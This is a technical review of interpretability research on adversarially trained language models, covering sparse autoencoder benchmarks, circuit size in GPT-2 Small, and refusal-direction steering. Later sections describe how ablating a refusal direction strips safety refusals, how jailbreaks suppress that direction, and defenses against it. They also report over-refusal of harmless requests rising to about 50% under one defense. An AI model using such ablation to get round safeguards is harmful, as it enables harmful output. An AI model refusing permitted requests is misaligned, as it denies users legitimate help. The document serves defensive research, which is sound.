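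In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the evaluations five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, so any variation in the scores was noise. The last column below gives the smallest difference between two single runs that would be significant at the 95% level.

| Evaluation | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a concept from one entry (113 datasets) | 0.763 | 0.004 |
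| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automatic labels | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 entries | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 entries | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The two removal tests also failed more basic checks. With 500 entries removed, both scores fell as SAEs trained longer. On artificial data with known features, a perfect SAE scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends against using either test.

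Chanin then trained four very similar Matryoshka SAEs, with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores could tell the four designs apart better than chance, and four of those seven measure reconstruction, so the scores most sensitive to small differences mostly measure compressibility. An improvement of 0.01 in label scores after adversarial training would be within the noise of a single run, even before allowing for differences between SAE seeds.

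### Small changes to the text

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed or added a single token in short texts to disturb the SAE's readings as much as possible. Afterward, the most active entries overlapped with the original ones by only about 20 to 30%. Swapping one word for a synonym that wasn't chosen to disturb the readings reduced the overlap by about 30%.

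The language model itself seemed much less affected. Linear probes on its activations still detected each text's topic, sentiment or harmfulness after the adversarial changes, and their miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. When asked what the text was about, the model rarely mentioned the altered token. Li and colleagues conclude that SAE readings are fragile even when the model's representation is largely intact.

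The comparison is not quite even, because each probe tests for one broad property while the overlap depends on every active entry. Replacing "doctor" with "surgeon" should change some features, even though the text is still about medicine. The synonym swaps also never switched on or off any of the individual entries Li and colleagues selected. Determining how much of the instability comes from the SAE would also require measuring how far the activations moved.

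Adversarial training could easily make these readings more stable, because the SAE's entries will usually change less if the model's activations move less when the text changes. That stability would be evidence that the representations resist perturbation, but not that they are legible.

### Training a model to suit an SAE

SAE scores can also improve without any robustness training, if the language model learns to produce activations that an SAE can rebuild. The training objective adds the SAE losses to the model's ordinary loss:

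$$L_{\text{model}}+\mu\cdot\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{L_{\text{reconstruction},i}}{\|h_i\|}+L_{\text{sparsity},i}\right)$$

Here N is the number of places in the network with an SAE, and μ sets the strength of the added term. Dividing by the size of the activations prevents the model from lowering the reconstruction error by shrinking them.

Researchers tried this on a tiny four-layer GPT-2, trained on Shakespeare one character at a time and without any attacks. To check that the model itself had changed, they discarded the SAEs used during training and fitted new ones. At most layers, the new SAEs preserved the model's predictions better than SAEs with the same number of active entries fitted to an ordinary model. The model's loss did not get worse.

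The resulting model is not necessarily easier to interpret, because it could reduce the number of active entries by merging features that often occur together, such as "medical text" and "question". The researchers saw no sign of this, but they examined only a toy model.

This makes such a model a useful comparison for an adversarially trained one. If the two have equal SAE scores but people can predict the adversarially trained model's features better from their labels, then adversarial training has contributed something beyond compressibility. If people do equally well on both, the benefit may come from compressibility alone, which can be achieved more directly.

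Resistance can also increase without any change to the model's weights. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) replaced activations with SAE reconstructions at run time and found that jailbreaks succeeded less often.

### Matching features between two models

Separate SAEs make it hard to tell whether a feature has changed or the SAE has merely chosen a different one. A crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, avoids some of this problem by learning one dictionary for both models. It receives the activations of models A and B on the same text, encodes them together into one list z, and rebuilds each model's activation with a separate decoder:

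$$\hat h^{A}=W_d^{A}z,\qquad \hat h^{B}=W_d^{B}z$$

Each entry i therefore has two directions, dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compares their lengths:

$$R_i=\frac{\|d_i^{A}\|}{\|d_i^{A}\|+\|d_i^{B}\|}$$

A value near 0.5 means both models have the feature, a value near 1 means only A has it, and a value near 0 means only B has it. If A is an ordinary model and B is its adversarially trained copy, these values could show which features the training removed, kept or added. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders to track features across successive checkpoints of one model, and the same method could track them during adversarial training.

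However, the ratio depends on scale. If adversarial training tripled a model's activations along one direction without changing the feature's meaning, R would be 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) counts only values between 0.3 and 0.7 as shared, so by its standard this feature would appear new. As with a probe's margin, rescaling the activations to a common overall scale would not correct this.

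The λ penalty used in training can also create false differences between models. If a feature contributes less to one model than to the other, the penalty may push its direction in that model to zero, even though the feature is present there. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) reports this problem and suggests that BatchTopK, which keeps the largest entries across a batch, may avoid it.

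Crosscoders seem to work better on a model and its fine-tuned copy than on models with different designs. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* compares a conventional model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The features did not separate clearly into shared and model-specific groups, and some supposedly shared ones pointed in exactly opposite directions in the two models. This may mean little for separately trained models, which have no common coordinates, but in a fine-tuned copy it would suggest that the feature's role had changed.

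Features found in only one model are the most interesting here and also the hardest to interpret. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary report by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, finds that such features tend to be active more often and to mix several meanings. So if the features unique to an adversarially trained model were hard to interpret, the crosscoder might be responsible. To check, one could train a second crosscoder on the ordinary model and a copy fine-tuned on the same data without attacks. If that copy's unique features were just as hard to interpret, the attacks would not be the cause.

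## GPT-2 trained with and without attacks: sparse features and circuit size

Nobody seems to have used a crosscoder to compare an ordinary language model with its adversarially trained copy. The closest comparison is Elimadi's GPT-2 Small study, which uses separate SAEs and also counts how many of the model's internal connections a task needs.

### Training the models

Elimadi first tried training from scratch, but after 9.9 billion tokens the ordinary model got only 55.4% on the main task, barely better than guessing. So Elimadi started every copy from the published GPT-2 Small checkpoint, which gets 99.7%, and trained it further on the same billion tokens of web text in the same order. One copy, the standard model, was trained without attacks. Six others were trained against ten-step attacks, with a radius ε of 5, 7.5 or 10% of the average embedding length and a weight α of 0.2 or 0.5 on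 the attacked loss.

The main task is indirect object identification (IOI). After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) analyzed GPT-2 Small by hand and traced this behavior mainly to 26 attention heads, which move information between tokens. The heads detect the names, exclude the one that appears twice, and output the other. The metric is the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John", and an answer is correct if this is positive.

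The second task, Greater-Than, comes from Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the next two digits should be higher than 32. If YY is the start year and p_y is the probability of the two digits y, the score is

$$\sum_{y>YY}p_y-\sum_{y\le YY}p_y$$

A score of 1 means that all the probability is on valid years.

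A model can appear robust just because the attack is too weak. One model trained from scratch against a one-step attack had a loss of 1.20 under that attack and 24.70 under a ten-step one. To rule this out, Elimadi required the losses under the two attacks to be within 0.10 nats of each other (nats are the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). Four of the six adversarially trained models passed. The most robust of these, with ε at 10% and α at 0.5, is the "robust model" in the main comparison.

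On new text, the ten-step attack raised the standard model's loss by 1.642 nats, making the correct next token about 5.2 times less likely. It raised the robust model's loss by 0.362 nats, making the correct token about 1.4 times less likely. All seven models still got at least 99.4% on IOI. Both attacks disturb embeddings, so these figures don't measure how well the robust model resists attacks made of real text.

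### Fewer active features

Elimadi trained SAEs with 12,288 entries, about 32 of them active per token, on the residual stream entering block 8 of 12. With three random seeds per model, the mean squared error averaged 1.160 for the standard model and 1.129 for the robust one. The 2.65% difference is small but well outside the variation between seeds. When all activations had the same length, the robust model's error was about 12% lower, so smaller activations don't explain the improvement.

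On IOI prompts, 1,612 SAE entries were active in the standard model and 1,196 in the robust one, counting entries active at any of four tokens (the three mentions of names and the last token). On Greater-Than, the counts were 563 and 360. In the robust model, 276 entries accounted for 90% of the estimated influence on the IOI score, compared with 343 in the standard model. But those 276 were a slightly larger share of the active entries (23.1% against 21.3%), so influence was no more concentrated in the robust model.

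Because both SAEs use about 32 entries per token on ordinary text, the smaller total may mean that the robust model activates the same entries on more of the prompts. That could happen if its features were more general, or if the model had stopped distinguishing some of the names, places or objects in the prompts.

### The eigenvalue spectrum

Elimadi also used a measure that needs no SAE. Take a layer's activations on many tokens and find the directions along which they vary most. The variances along these directions, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, are the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix. In many networks they fall off roughly as a power of their rank:

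$$\lambda_i\propto i^{-a}$$

The exponent a is called α-ReQ, which is unrelated to the α in the training loss. A larger exponent means fewer directions hold most of the variance. Elimadi estimated it by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of λᵢ and i for ranks 6 to 691 of 768. Across layers, it averaged 0.923 in the standard model and 0.987 in the robust one. With these exponents, variance falls by a factor of 8.4 between the 10th and 100th directions in the standard model and by a factor of 9.7 in the robust one.

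The participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², also summarizes this spectrum, without requiring a fit. It equals the number of directions when all have the same variance and is smaller when a few dominate. The table lists the models from least to most robust. Its SAE errors differ slightly from those above because they come from a version of the SAE with a fixed activation threshold. Its feature counts are averages over three seeds.

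| Training | Loss increase under attack | SAE error | Active features, IOI | α-ReQ | Participation ratio | Greater-Than score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.642 | 1.153 | 1,601 | 0.923 | 3.82 | 0.671 |
| ε 5%, α 0.2 | 0.655 | 1.132 | 1,483 | 0.947 | 3.69 | 0.609 |
| ε 7.5%, α 0.2 | 0.556 | 1.128 | 1,408 | 0.955 | 3.70 | 0.584 |
| ε 10%, α 0.2 | 0.495 | 1.124 | 1,371 | 0.961 | 3.68 | 0.554 |
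| ε 5%, α 0.5 | 0.494 | 1.143 | 1,370 | 0.964 | 3.78 | 0.559 |
| ε 7.5%, α 0.5 | 0.413 | 1.130 | 1,266 | 0.976 | 3.73 | 0.500 |
| ε 10%, α 0.5 | 0.362 | 1.126 | 1,182 | 0.987 | 3.72 | 0.442 |

Elimadi takes the rise in α-ReQ as confirmation that the SAE results are not an artifact of SAE training. That seems right, but the rise also suggests a less interesting reason for the lower SAE error, which is that fewer directions hold most of the variance. The table gives weak evidence for this. At every radius, raising α from 0.2 to 0.5 made the model more robust but also raised both the SAE error and the participation ratio. The error therefore seems to follow the concentration of variance at least as much as it follows robustness.

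The spectrum is a poor guide to legibility. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured it throughout the ordinary training of several language models. Variance first collapsed onto a few directions, then spread out, then concentrated again. During the initial collapse the models produced repetitive text that ignored the context, so a model can have very compact activations and barely work.

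The directions with the most variance may not be the most useful. OLMo-2-7B answered 97.0% of a set of science questions correctly, both before and after Li and colleagues removed its top 50 directions. With only those 50 directions, it got 30.8%. Before the GPT-2 study, *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (2020) had already examined the link between robustness and how quickly variance decays across directions. It trained artificial networks to have the 1/n spectrum seen in brain recordings and examined how they responded to adversarial attacks.

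### Circuits and faithfulness

A model with compressible activations could still spread a task over many connections. To measure this, Elimadi treated GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs as nodes of a graph, with 32,491 edges that carry one component's output to a later component's input. Elimadi then asked how few edges can reproduce the model's behavior on a task.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced the method, EAP-IG, which requires a corrupted version of each prompt. For IOI, this is the same sentence with the two names swapped.

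1. Run the model on both versions and record how the value carried by each edge differs between them.
2. Blend the two versions' embeddings in five proportions. For each blend, compute the gradient of the task score with respect to the input at the end of the edge, then average the gradients.
3. Multiply the results of steps 1 and 2 to estimate how much the edge matters, and average over prompts.
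4. Keep the k edges with the largest estimates, positive or negative. Run the original prompt, but give every other edge its value from the corrupted one.

If Y is the average task score, the faithfulness of the resulting circuit is

$$F(k)=\frac{Y_{\text{circuit}}-Y_{\text{corrupted}}}{Y_{\text{original}}-Y_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A circuit with F = 1 matches the full model. For IOI, the other name is the answer to the corrupted prompt, so a circuit with F = 0.5 scores the two names about equally. At F = 0.7, its preference for the right name is only about 40% as strong as the full model's.

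| Edges kept | Share of all edges | F, standard model | F, robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.8% | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 512 | 1.6% | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 3.1% | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 6.2% | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 12.3% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 24.6% | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 49.2% | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The standard model needs 512 edges to reach 70% faithfulness, and the robust model needs 1,000. At 85% both need 1,000. At 90% the standard model needs 4,000 and the robust model 1,000, and at 95% they need 16,000 and 2,000. Elimadi counts a set of edges as a circuit only if it reaches at least 85% faithfulness, so by that definition the robust model's circuit is never larger. However, the robust model's simpler activations didn't come with a smaller circuit at 85%, and at 95% the standard model's "circuit" is half the network.

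### How reliable is the edge count?

The eightfold difference at 95% depends heavily on the shape of the curves. With 1,000 edges, the models are only 4 points apart. The standard model's curve then stays almost flat up to 8,000 edges, so a small shift could change the number of edges it needs by thousands. The robust model's curve also dips, from 0.97 at 2,000 edges to 0.92 at 4,000. If a circuit had to stay above 95% as edges were added, the robust model would need 8,000 edges and the difference would be twofold.

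The direction of the result is more convincing than its size. All six adversarially trained models reached 95% with 2,000 edges. In a second pair trained on different web text, the robust model needed 2,000 edges and the standard one 8,000. But Elimadi compared all six models with the same standard model and trained each model only once.

The choice of prompts may matter too. Elimadi used one set of 200 IOI prompts and did not repeat the search on resampled ones. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated such searches 100 times on resampled data. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of the resulting circuits shared an average of 56% of their combined edges, although GPT-2 Small was more stable than the larger models. The number of edges may vary less than which edges are included, but it also depends on the search settings.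 For a Llama model on Greater-Than, Méloux and colleagues found that six settings gave circuits with nearly the same error but between 10 and 28 edges.

A better search method can also find a smaller circuit in the same model. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) found an IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small that was as faithful as the next-best method's but had 2.65 times fewer edges. Each measured circuit size is therefore only an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit, and it may be closer to that minimum for one model than for another.

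EAP-IG might find smaller circuits in the robust model even if both models need equally many edges. It estimates each edge's importance from gradients at five blends of embeddings, and such estimates are more accurate when gradients change slowly. Training against embedding attacks makes a model's output change less abruptly as its embeddings change, so EAP-IG might rank the robust model's edges better and include fewer unnecessary ones.

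EAP-IG has trouble with IOI in ordinary GPT-2 Small. In the paper that introduced the method, Hanna and colleagues found that its IOI circuits leveled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits found by testing each edge directly soon passed 0.8. Direct testing is slow but clearly feasible for a model of this size, so researchers could repeat the comparison that way. If the robust model's advantage disappeared, that would mean EAP-IG works better on the robust model, which is useful but doesn't show that the model has a simpler mechanism.

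A more interesting possibility is that the robust model needs fewer edges because it handles both orders of the names in the same way. Half of the prompts begin with the name that will be the answer and half with the other name. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that GPT-2 Small uses different circuits for prompts with different templates, even within one task, so a circuit that covers several templates may combine several mechanisms. Handling both orders in the same way would make the robust model somewhat more concept-like, since the order of the names doesn't affect who receives the drink. Finding a separate circuit for each order in both models would test this.

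The models are also matched only on accuracy. Two models can both be right 99% of the time even if the logit difference between the right and wrong names is much larger in one of them. Wu and colleagues report that faithfulness scores tend to be worse on prompts where the model's behavior is weaker, so the comparison would be fairer between models with similar logit differences.

Finally, the count depends on what the removed edges receive. Swapping the names keeps everything the two prompts share, including the information that a name should come next. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recommends setting removed edges to zero if the circuit should include the mechanism for deciding to output a name. The robust model's 2,000 edges are therefore enough to choose between two names, but they don't cover everything the model does to complete the sentence.

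### From simplicity to legibility

If the robust model does need fewer features and edges, there would be less to inspect. But no person or automatic labeler judged the SAE features, so we do not know whether the robust model's 1,196 active features are easier to name than the standard model's 1,612. Elimadi plans to release the models and SAEs, so others could then fairly easily label both sets of features and test how well the labels predict activity on new text.

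The circuits would need a similar check. Wang and colleagues could explain theirs because they gave each group of heads a role and tested it. For example, they concluded that some heads copy names, and confirmed that when one of these heads attends to a name, that name is among its five strongest predictions more than 95% of the time. In the robust model, the same heads may play the same roles, or a smaller circuit may follow a rule nobody would recognize.

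Research on weight-sparse transformers, whose training forces most weights to zero, also began with circuit size. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports circuits about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with a similar loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) then tested whether single weights can be explained, which the GPT-2 comparison did not do. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be, far more than in ordinary models.

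The robust model may also be simpler because it can do less. Its Greater-Than score was 0.442, compared with 0.671 for the standard model and 0.706 for the original checkpoint, and scores fell almost steadily as robustness increased. Some of this drop could come from the model giving less probability to two-digit numbers in general, since the score uses probabilities over the whole vocabulary. The number of active features fell by 36% on Greater-Than and 26% on IOI, so the larger reduction came on the task where the model got worse. Elimadi therefore treats only IOI as a fair comparison.

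High accuracy on IOI doesn't rule out a loss of ability, because the task is too easy. A model can pass by detecting which name appears twice, so it could lose many finer distinctions and still score at least 99%. A better test would use tasks that the standard model gets right perhaps 70 or 80% of the time, and compare features and circuits only on tasks where the robust model does equally well.

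The study also lacks a copy trained with random disturbances of the same length, a control that Casper and colleagues used for latent adversarial training. Random noise can make a network smoother and might also reduce the number of active features. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the change comes from defending against worst-case disturbances in particular.

### Other models and attacks

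As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of this comparison, or a version that uses a larger language model or latent adversarial training. Elimadi cites two earlier studies that combine circuits with adversarial examples, but one examined a fixed GPT-2 Small and the other compared languages. The results therefore rest on one small model, one layer for the SAEs, one kind of attack and one task on which the models perform equally well.

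A much larger model might respond to adversarial training in the opposite way. GPT-2 Small probably has little spare capacity, and in the image networks studied in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, adversarial training added features when the networks had more spare capacity.

A version of the experiment could use latent adversarial training and perturb the activations at block 8, where the SAEs read them. The training would then act directly on the features being counted. It would not directly push the embeddings to become smoother, so EAP-IG would have less of an artificial advantage. If the robust model still needed far fewer edges, that would be better evidence that the training had simplified the mechanism itself.

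## Steering and ablation: how much a direction controls

A count of active features or circuit edges only shows how much there is to inspect. Steering and directional ablation test more directly whether the model uses a feature as its name suggests, by changing activations along one direction and observing how the answers change. Most such experiments on adversarially trained models concern refusal, which is easy to recognize in an answer and is usually the behavior developers want to protect.

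### Adding and removing a direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and computed the difference between the mean activations:

$$r=\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[h]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[h]$$

This gave one candidate for every layer and every token of the formatting that follows a request. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on other requests while changing little else. If r̂ is the unit vector along r, steering by a length s and ablation are

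$$h'=h+s\,\hat r\qquad\text{and}\qquad h'=h-(\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r$$

Adding r at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests, such as one about the benefits of yoga. Removing the component along r̂ at every layer and token sharply reduced their refusals of harmful requests.

Steering measures how large a disturbance along a direction a model can withstand, while ablation measures how much the model depends on that direction. Suppose adversarial training triples every activation's component along r̂ and the next layer divides it by three. A steering step of length 1 then has a third of its former effect, so the model is harder to steer. Ablation has the same effect as before, because it still removes the whole component.

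Zero is not always a neutral value for the component. If harmless requests average 2 along r̂ and harmful ones average 6, setting the component to zero moves both away from their usual values. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) set the component to its average over harmless requests instead, because performance fell in small early tests that used zero.

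### Measuring control

Steering results are hard to compare between models unless they take length into account. The experiments in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) needed a different steering strength for each model, because the directions differed in length. A reasonable measure of efficacy is

$$E=\frac{R_v-R_u}{s}$$

where R_v is the share of harmless requests the model refuses after steering by a length s along the chosen direction, and R_u is the average share after steering by the same length along random directions. If steering by a length of 5 produces refusals 82% of the time along the refusal direction and 7% of the time along random ones, E is 15 percentage points per unit. Since no model can refuse more than 100% of requests, E falls once steering is strong enough, so the comparison should use lengths at which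 neither model is near that limit.

Ablation needs a different control, one that moves the activations as far as the ablation does but in a random direction. Ablating a random direction hardly disturbs the model, because an activation of length 50 in 4,096 dimensions typically has a component of only about 0.8 along that direction. The component along the refusal direction may be many times larger.

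Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, used such a length-matched control in the opposite experiment, restoring a direction. A jailbreak that scrambles word order succeeded 82% of the time against a Gemma model with extra refusal training and suppressed the model's refusal direction by 96%. Restoring the direction cut the success rate to zero, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%. This is good evidence that the direction itself matters. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses random sets of SAE features as a control, which is useful when the tested direction is an average of SAE features.

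Steering can also damage the model. Arditi and colleagues found that ablation left scores on general knowledge and mathematics mostly unchanged but consistently lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions. In the largest model of each family, TruthfulQA scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to what models refuse to discuss, so the drop may come from removing refusal rather than from wider damage. The model's loss on unrelated text is a cleaner check, and by that measure Arditi and colleagues found that ablation did less damage than adding a direction.

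An average effect can hide failures on individual prompts. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering moved the average as intended but moved 29 to 43% of samples the opposite way. We would expect fewer reversals if a direction represented the named concept, so the share of reversed samples is worth reporting along with E.

### Llama 2 with and without latent adversarial training

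Abbas and colleagues ran the most detailed ablation experiment on latent adversarial training (LAT). They compared a baseline, Llama-2-7B-chat with its standard safety tuning, with the copies trained against attacks on the embeddings or on layer 4. To find each model's refusal direction, they paired 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones and took the difference in mean activations at the last token in layer 14.

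They also examined how much the 100 pairs' activation differences had in common. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the direction that accounts for as much of the differences as possible, then the best direction at right angles to it, and so on. If σₖ is the k-th singular value, component k's share is

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}$$

The first component's share was about 54% in the LAT model, 49% in the baseline and 44% in the embedding-trained model. The second component's share was about 20% in the LAT model and 5% in each of the others.

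Abbas and colleagues then removed a refusal direction from every layer and token and gave each model 520 harmful requests. They tried each model's own direction and those from the other models. The table shows how often the models still refused, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Own direction removed | Baseline's direction removed | LAT model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20.4% (16.9 to 23.9) | same as own | 10.8% (8.1 to 13.4) |
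| Embedding-space training | 38.1% (33.9 to 42.3) | 24.0% (20.4 to 27.7) | 13.7% (10.7 to 16.6) |
| LAT | 16.9% (13.7 to 20.1) | 25.8% (22.0 to 29.5) | same as own |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT concentrates refusal in fewer dimensions and so makes the model more vulnerable to removal of its own refusal direction. The evidence for greater vulnerability is weak. After each model lost its own direction, the LAT model refused 88 requests and the baseline refused 106. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the difference is 3.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.7. The embedding-trained model refused significantly more often than either.

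The experiment has no random-direction control, and removing a direction may have moved the activations further in one model than in another. Removing directions at layers 2 to 4 of the LAT model also produced unusually many invalid answers. But layer 14 was the most effective layer in all three models, so the choice of layer doesn't seem to favor any one model in the main comparison.

### Does LAT improve the representation of refusal?

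The paper's title calls the change an improvement, which is true in the narrow sense that two directions account for more of the difference between harmful and harmless requests. That makes the representation simpler in one sense, but the directions need not mean anything to a person. The harmful requests came from one dataset and the harmless ones from another, so the second direction could reflect a difference in topic, length or phrasing. Abbas and colleagues removed only the difference in means, so their experiment doesn't show whether the second direction affects refusal.

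Harmful and harmless requests are separated less well in their plots. This doesn't necessarily contradict the SVD result, since the plots may have left out the direction that separates the requests best. But weaker separation is odd when the representation had supposedly become clearer.

Even if LAT did make the refusal direction more effective, a direction can control refusal without matching the human concept. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know exactly what their directions mean. The probe experiments showed that a model can represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a direction computed from the difference between harmful and harmless requests may mix the two.

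Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found that one direction was enough to control refusals that come from safety training, and that several distinct directions worked about equally well. They then told the models to refuse everything and asked harmless questions, such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion. The directions that controlled safety refusals did not fully control these refusals, and neither did sets of five directions built for them. Wang and colleagues counted a model as having stopped refusing only if it gave a coherent answer. "Refusal direction" is too broad a name for what these models have, because people would call both behaviors refusal.

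A direction can also steer a model effectively when the tokens it promotes don't reveal its meaning. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) compared refusal directions from three methods, one using a difference in means and two using training. The directions differed considerably (cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42) but worked through nearly the same circuit (about 90% overlap or more). One way to interpret a direction is to compute which tokens it makes more likely. For one of the trained directions in Gemma 2 2B, the top tokens included fragments of web addresses and the Italian word for "disambiguation". After individual attention heads had processed the same direction, the top tokens included "prohibition" and "forbidding".

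So an added direction may be meaningless even when the mechanism it activates is partly readable. Cheng and colleagues could also set 85 to 96% of a direction's entries to zero and keep most of its effect, so much of the vector has little to do with refusal. To judge whether LAT makes refusal more concept-like, researchers would have to compare what the directions do inside each model, since comparing refusal rates can't settle the question.

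### A cleaner direction in a more resistant model

If adversarial training made representations more concept-like, the estimated direction might lie closer to the one the model actually uses, and steering should work better. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, give some evidence for this link. They tested six models on 38 datasets and measured how well two classes of activations separate:

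$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+)+\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

Here μ is the difference in means, and the denominator is the total variance within the two classes. This ratio correlated at 0.76 with steerability, the rate at which the model's preference for the intended answer rises with steering strength. In artificial data with a known true direction, the ratio correlated at 0.91 with how well μ matched that direction. It was almost unrelated to the largest overlap between feature directions, so a change in superposition alone might not affect it.

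Some of the correlation in real models may come from the choice of units. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured strength in multiples of μ, so a longer μ means both a larger SNR and a longer step. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also reports that better-separated classes had larger effects and fewer reversals. But *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the size of the separation and steering quality across 50 behaviors. The link is clearly not universal, although the measures differ, since a large gap between two means is a poor separation if the classes are also widely spread.

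Resistance should have the opposite effect, because a model trained to keep its behavior under disturbances should respond less to each unit of steering. As a rough approximation, write efficacy as

$$E\approx c\,g$$

where c is the cosine similarity between the estimated direction and the one the model uses, and g is how much the behavior changes per unit along the latter. In this made-up example, g and E are in percentage points of refusal per unit.

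| Model | c | g | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Cleaner direction only | 0.8 | 10 | 8.0 |
| More resistant only | 0.5 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Both | 0.8 | 6 | 4.8 |

The model with both changes looks almost the same as the ordinary one. Efficacy could likewise fall even when the direction is cleaner, or rise even when resistance is greater.

Swapping directions between models can partly separate the quality of a direction from the resistance of a model, and Abbas and colleagues report several such swaps. Removing the LAT model's direction from the baseline left a refusal rate of 10.8%, compared with 20.4% after removing the baseline's own direction. The gap was larger in the embedding-trained model, where removing the LAT model's direction left 13.7% and removing the embedding-trained model's own direction left 38.1%. Removing the LAT model's direction therefore suppressed refusal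 better in general, and the embedding-trained model seemed resistant largely because the direction extracted from it was poor.

With the LAT direction removed, the LAT model refused 16.9% of requests and the baseline refused 10.8%. With the baseline's direction removed, they refused 25.8% and 20.4%. LAT seems to have produced a more effective direction, since removing it left fewer refusals in both models, and a model that depended somewhat less on that direction. Either effect could come from the extra fine-tuning rather than the attacks.

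Another approach is to steer each model just far enough to produce the same change in refusal, then compare the increase in loss on unrelated text. If adversarial training made a model half as sensitive in every direction, the steering vector would need to be twice as long, but the side effects would stay about the same. A smaller increase in loss would then suggest a cleaner direction. If the training made only refusal resistant, the longer vector could raise the loss more even though the direction was just as clean. Steering along random directions would help here too, because it shows how sensitive each model is in general.

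### Training with the refusal direction removed

Some defenses remove a refusal direction during training so that the model learns to refuse without it. Yu and colleagues call their version refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT). They chose it after finding that four kinds of jailbreak all suppress the refusal direction, and that restoring the direction makes the jailbreaks much less effective. They also found that the direction is close to the worst-case perturbation in some layers, so removing it can replace a compute-intensive search for that perturbation.

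1. Every few steps, recompute the refusal direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.
2. On harmful requests, remove the direction from the activations with a set probability.
3. Train the model to refuse those requests anyway.
4. Train it to answer harmless requests with its activations left alone.

With the refusal direction removed, the original Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers 53.3% of the time, compared with 10.4% after ReFAT. The direction still affected the ReFAT model's answers. In Yu and colleagues' examples, when the direction was removed, the model opened in a playful or cooperative tone, then declined the request. A test based only on the first few words might have counted these answers as compliance.

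*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRefusal, a defense that computes the direction once and removes it at random layers and tokens during training. It also trains the model to refuse after a harmful answer has begun. On Llama-3-8B, the defense cut the success rate of ablation from 92.5% to 0.2%. But it lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality, from 6.89 to 5.94. In a separate set of runs, the model refused 20.0% of harmless requests when trained without ablation, 28.5% at the recommended ablation probability, and 49.5% when training always removed the direction.

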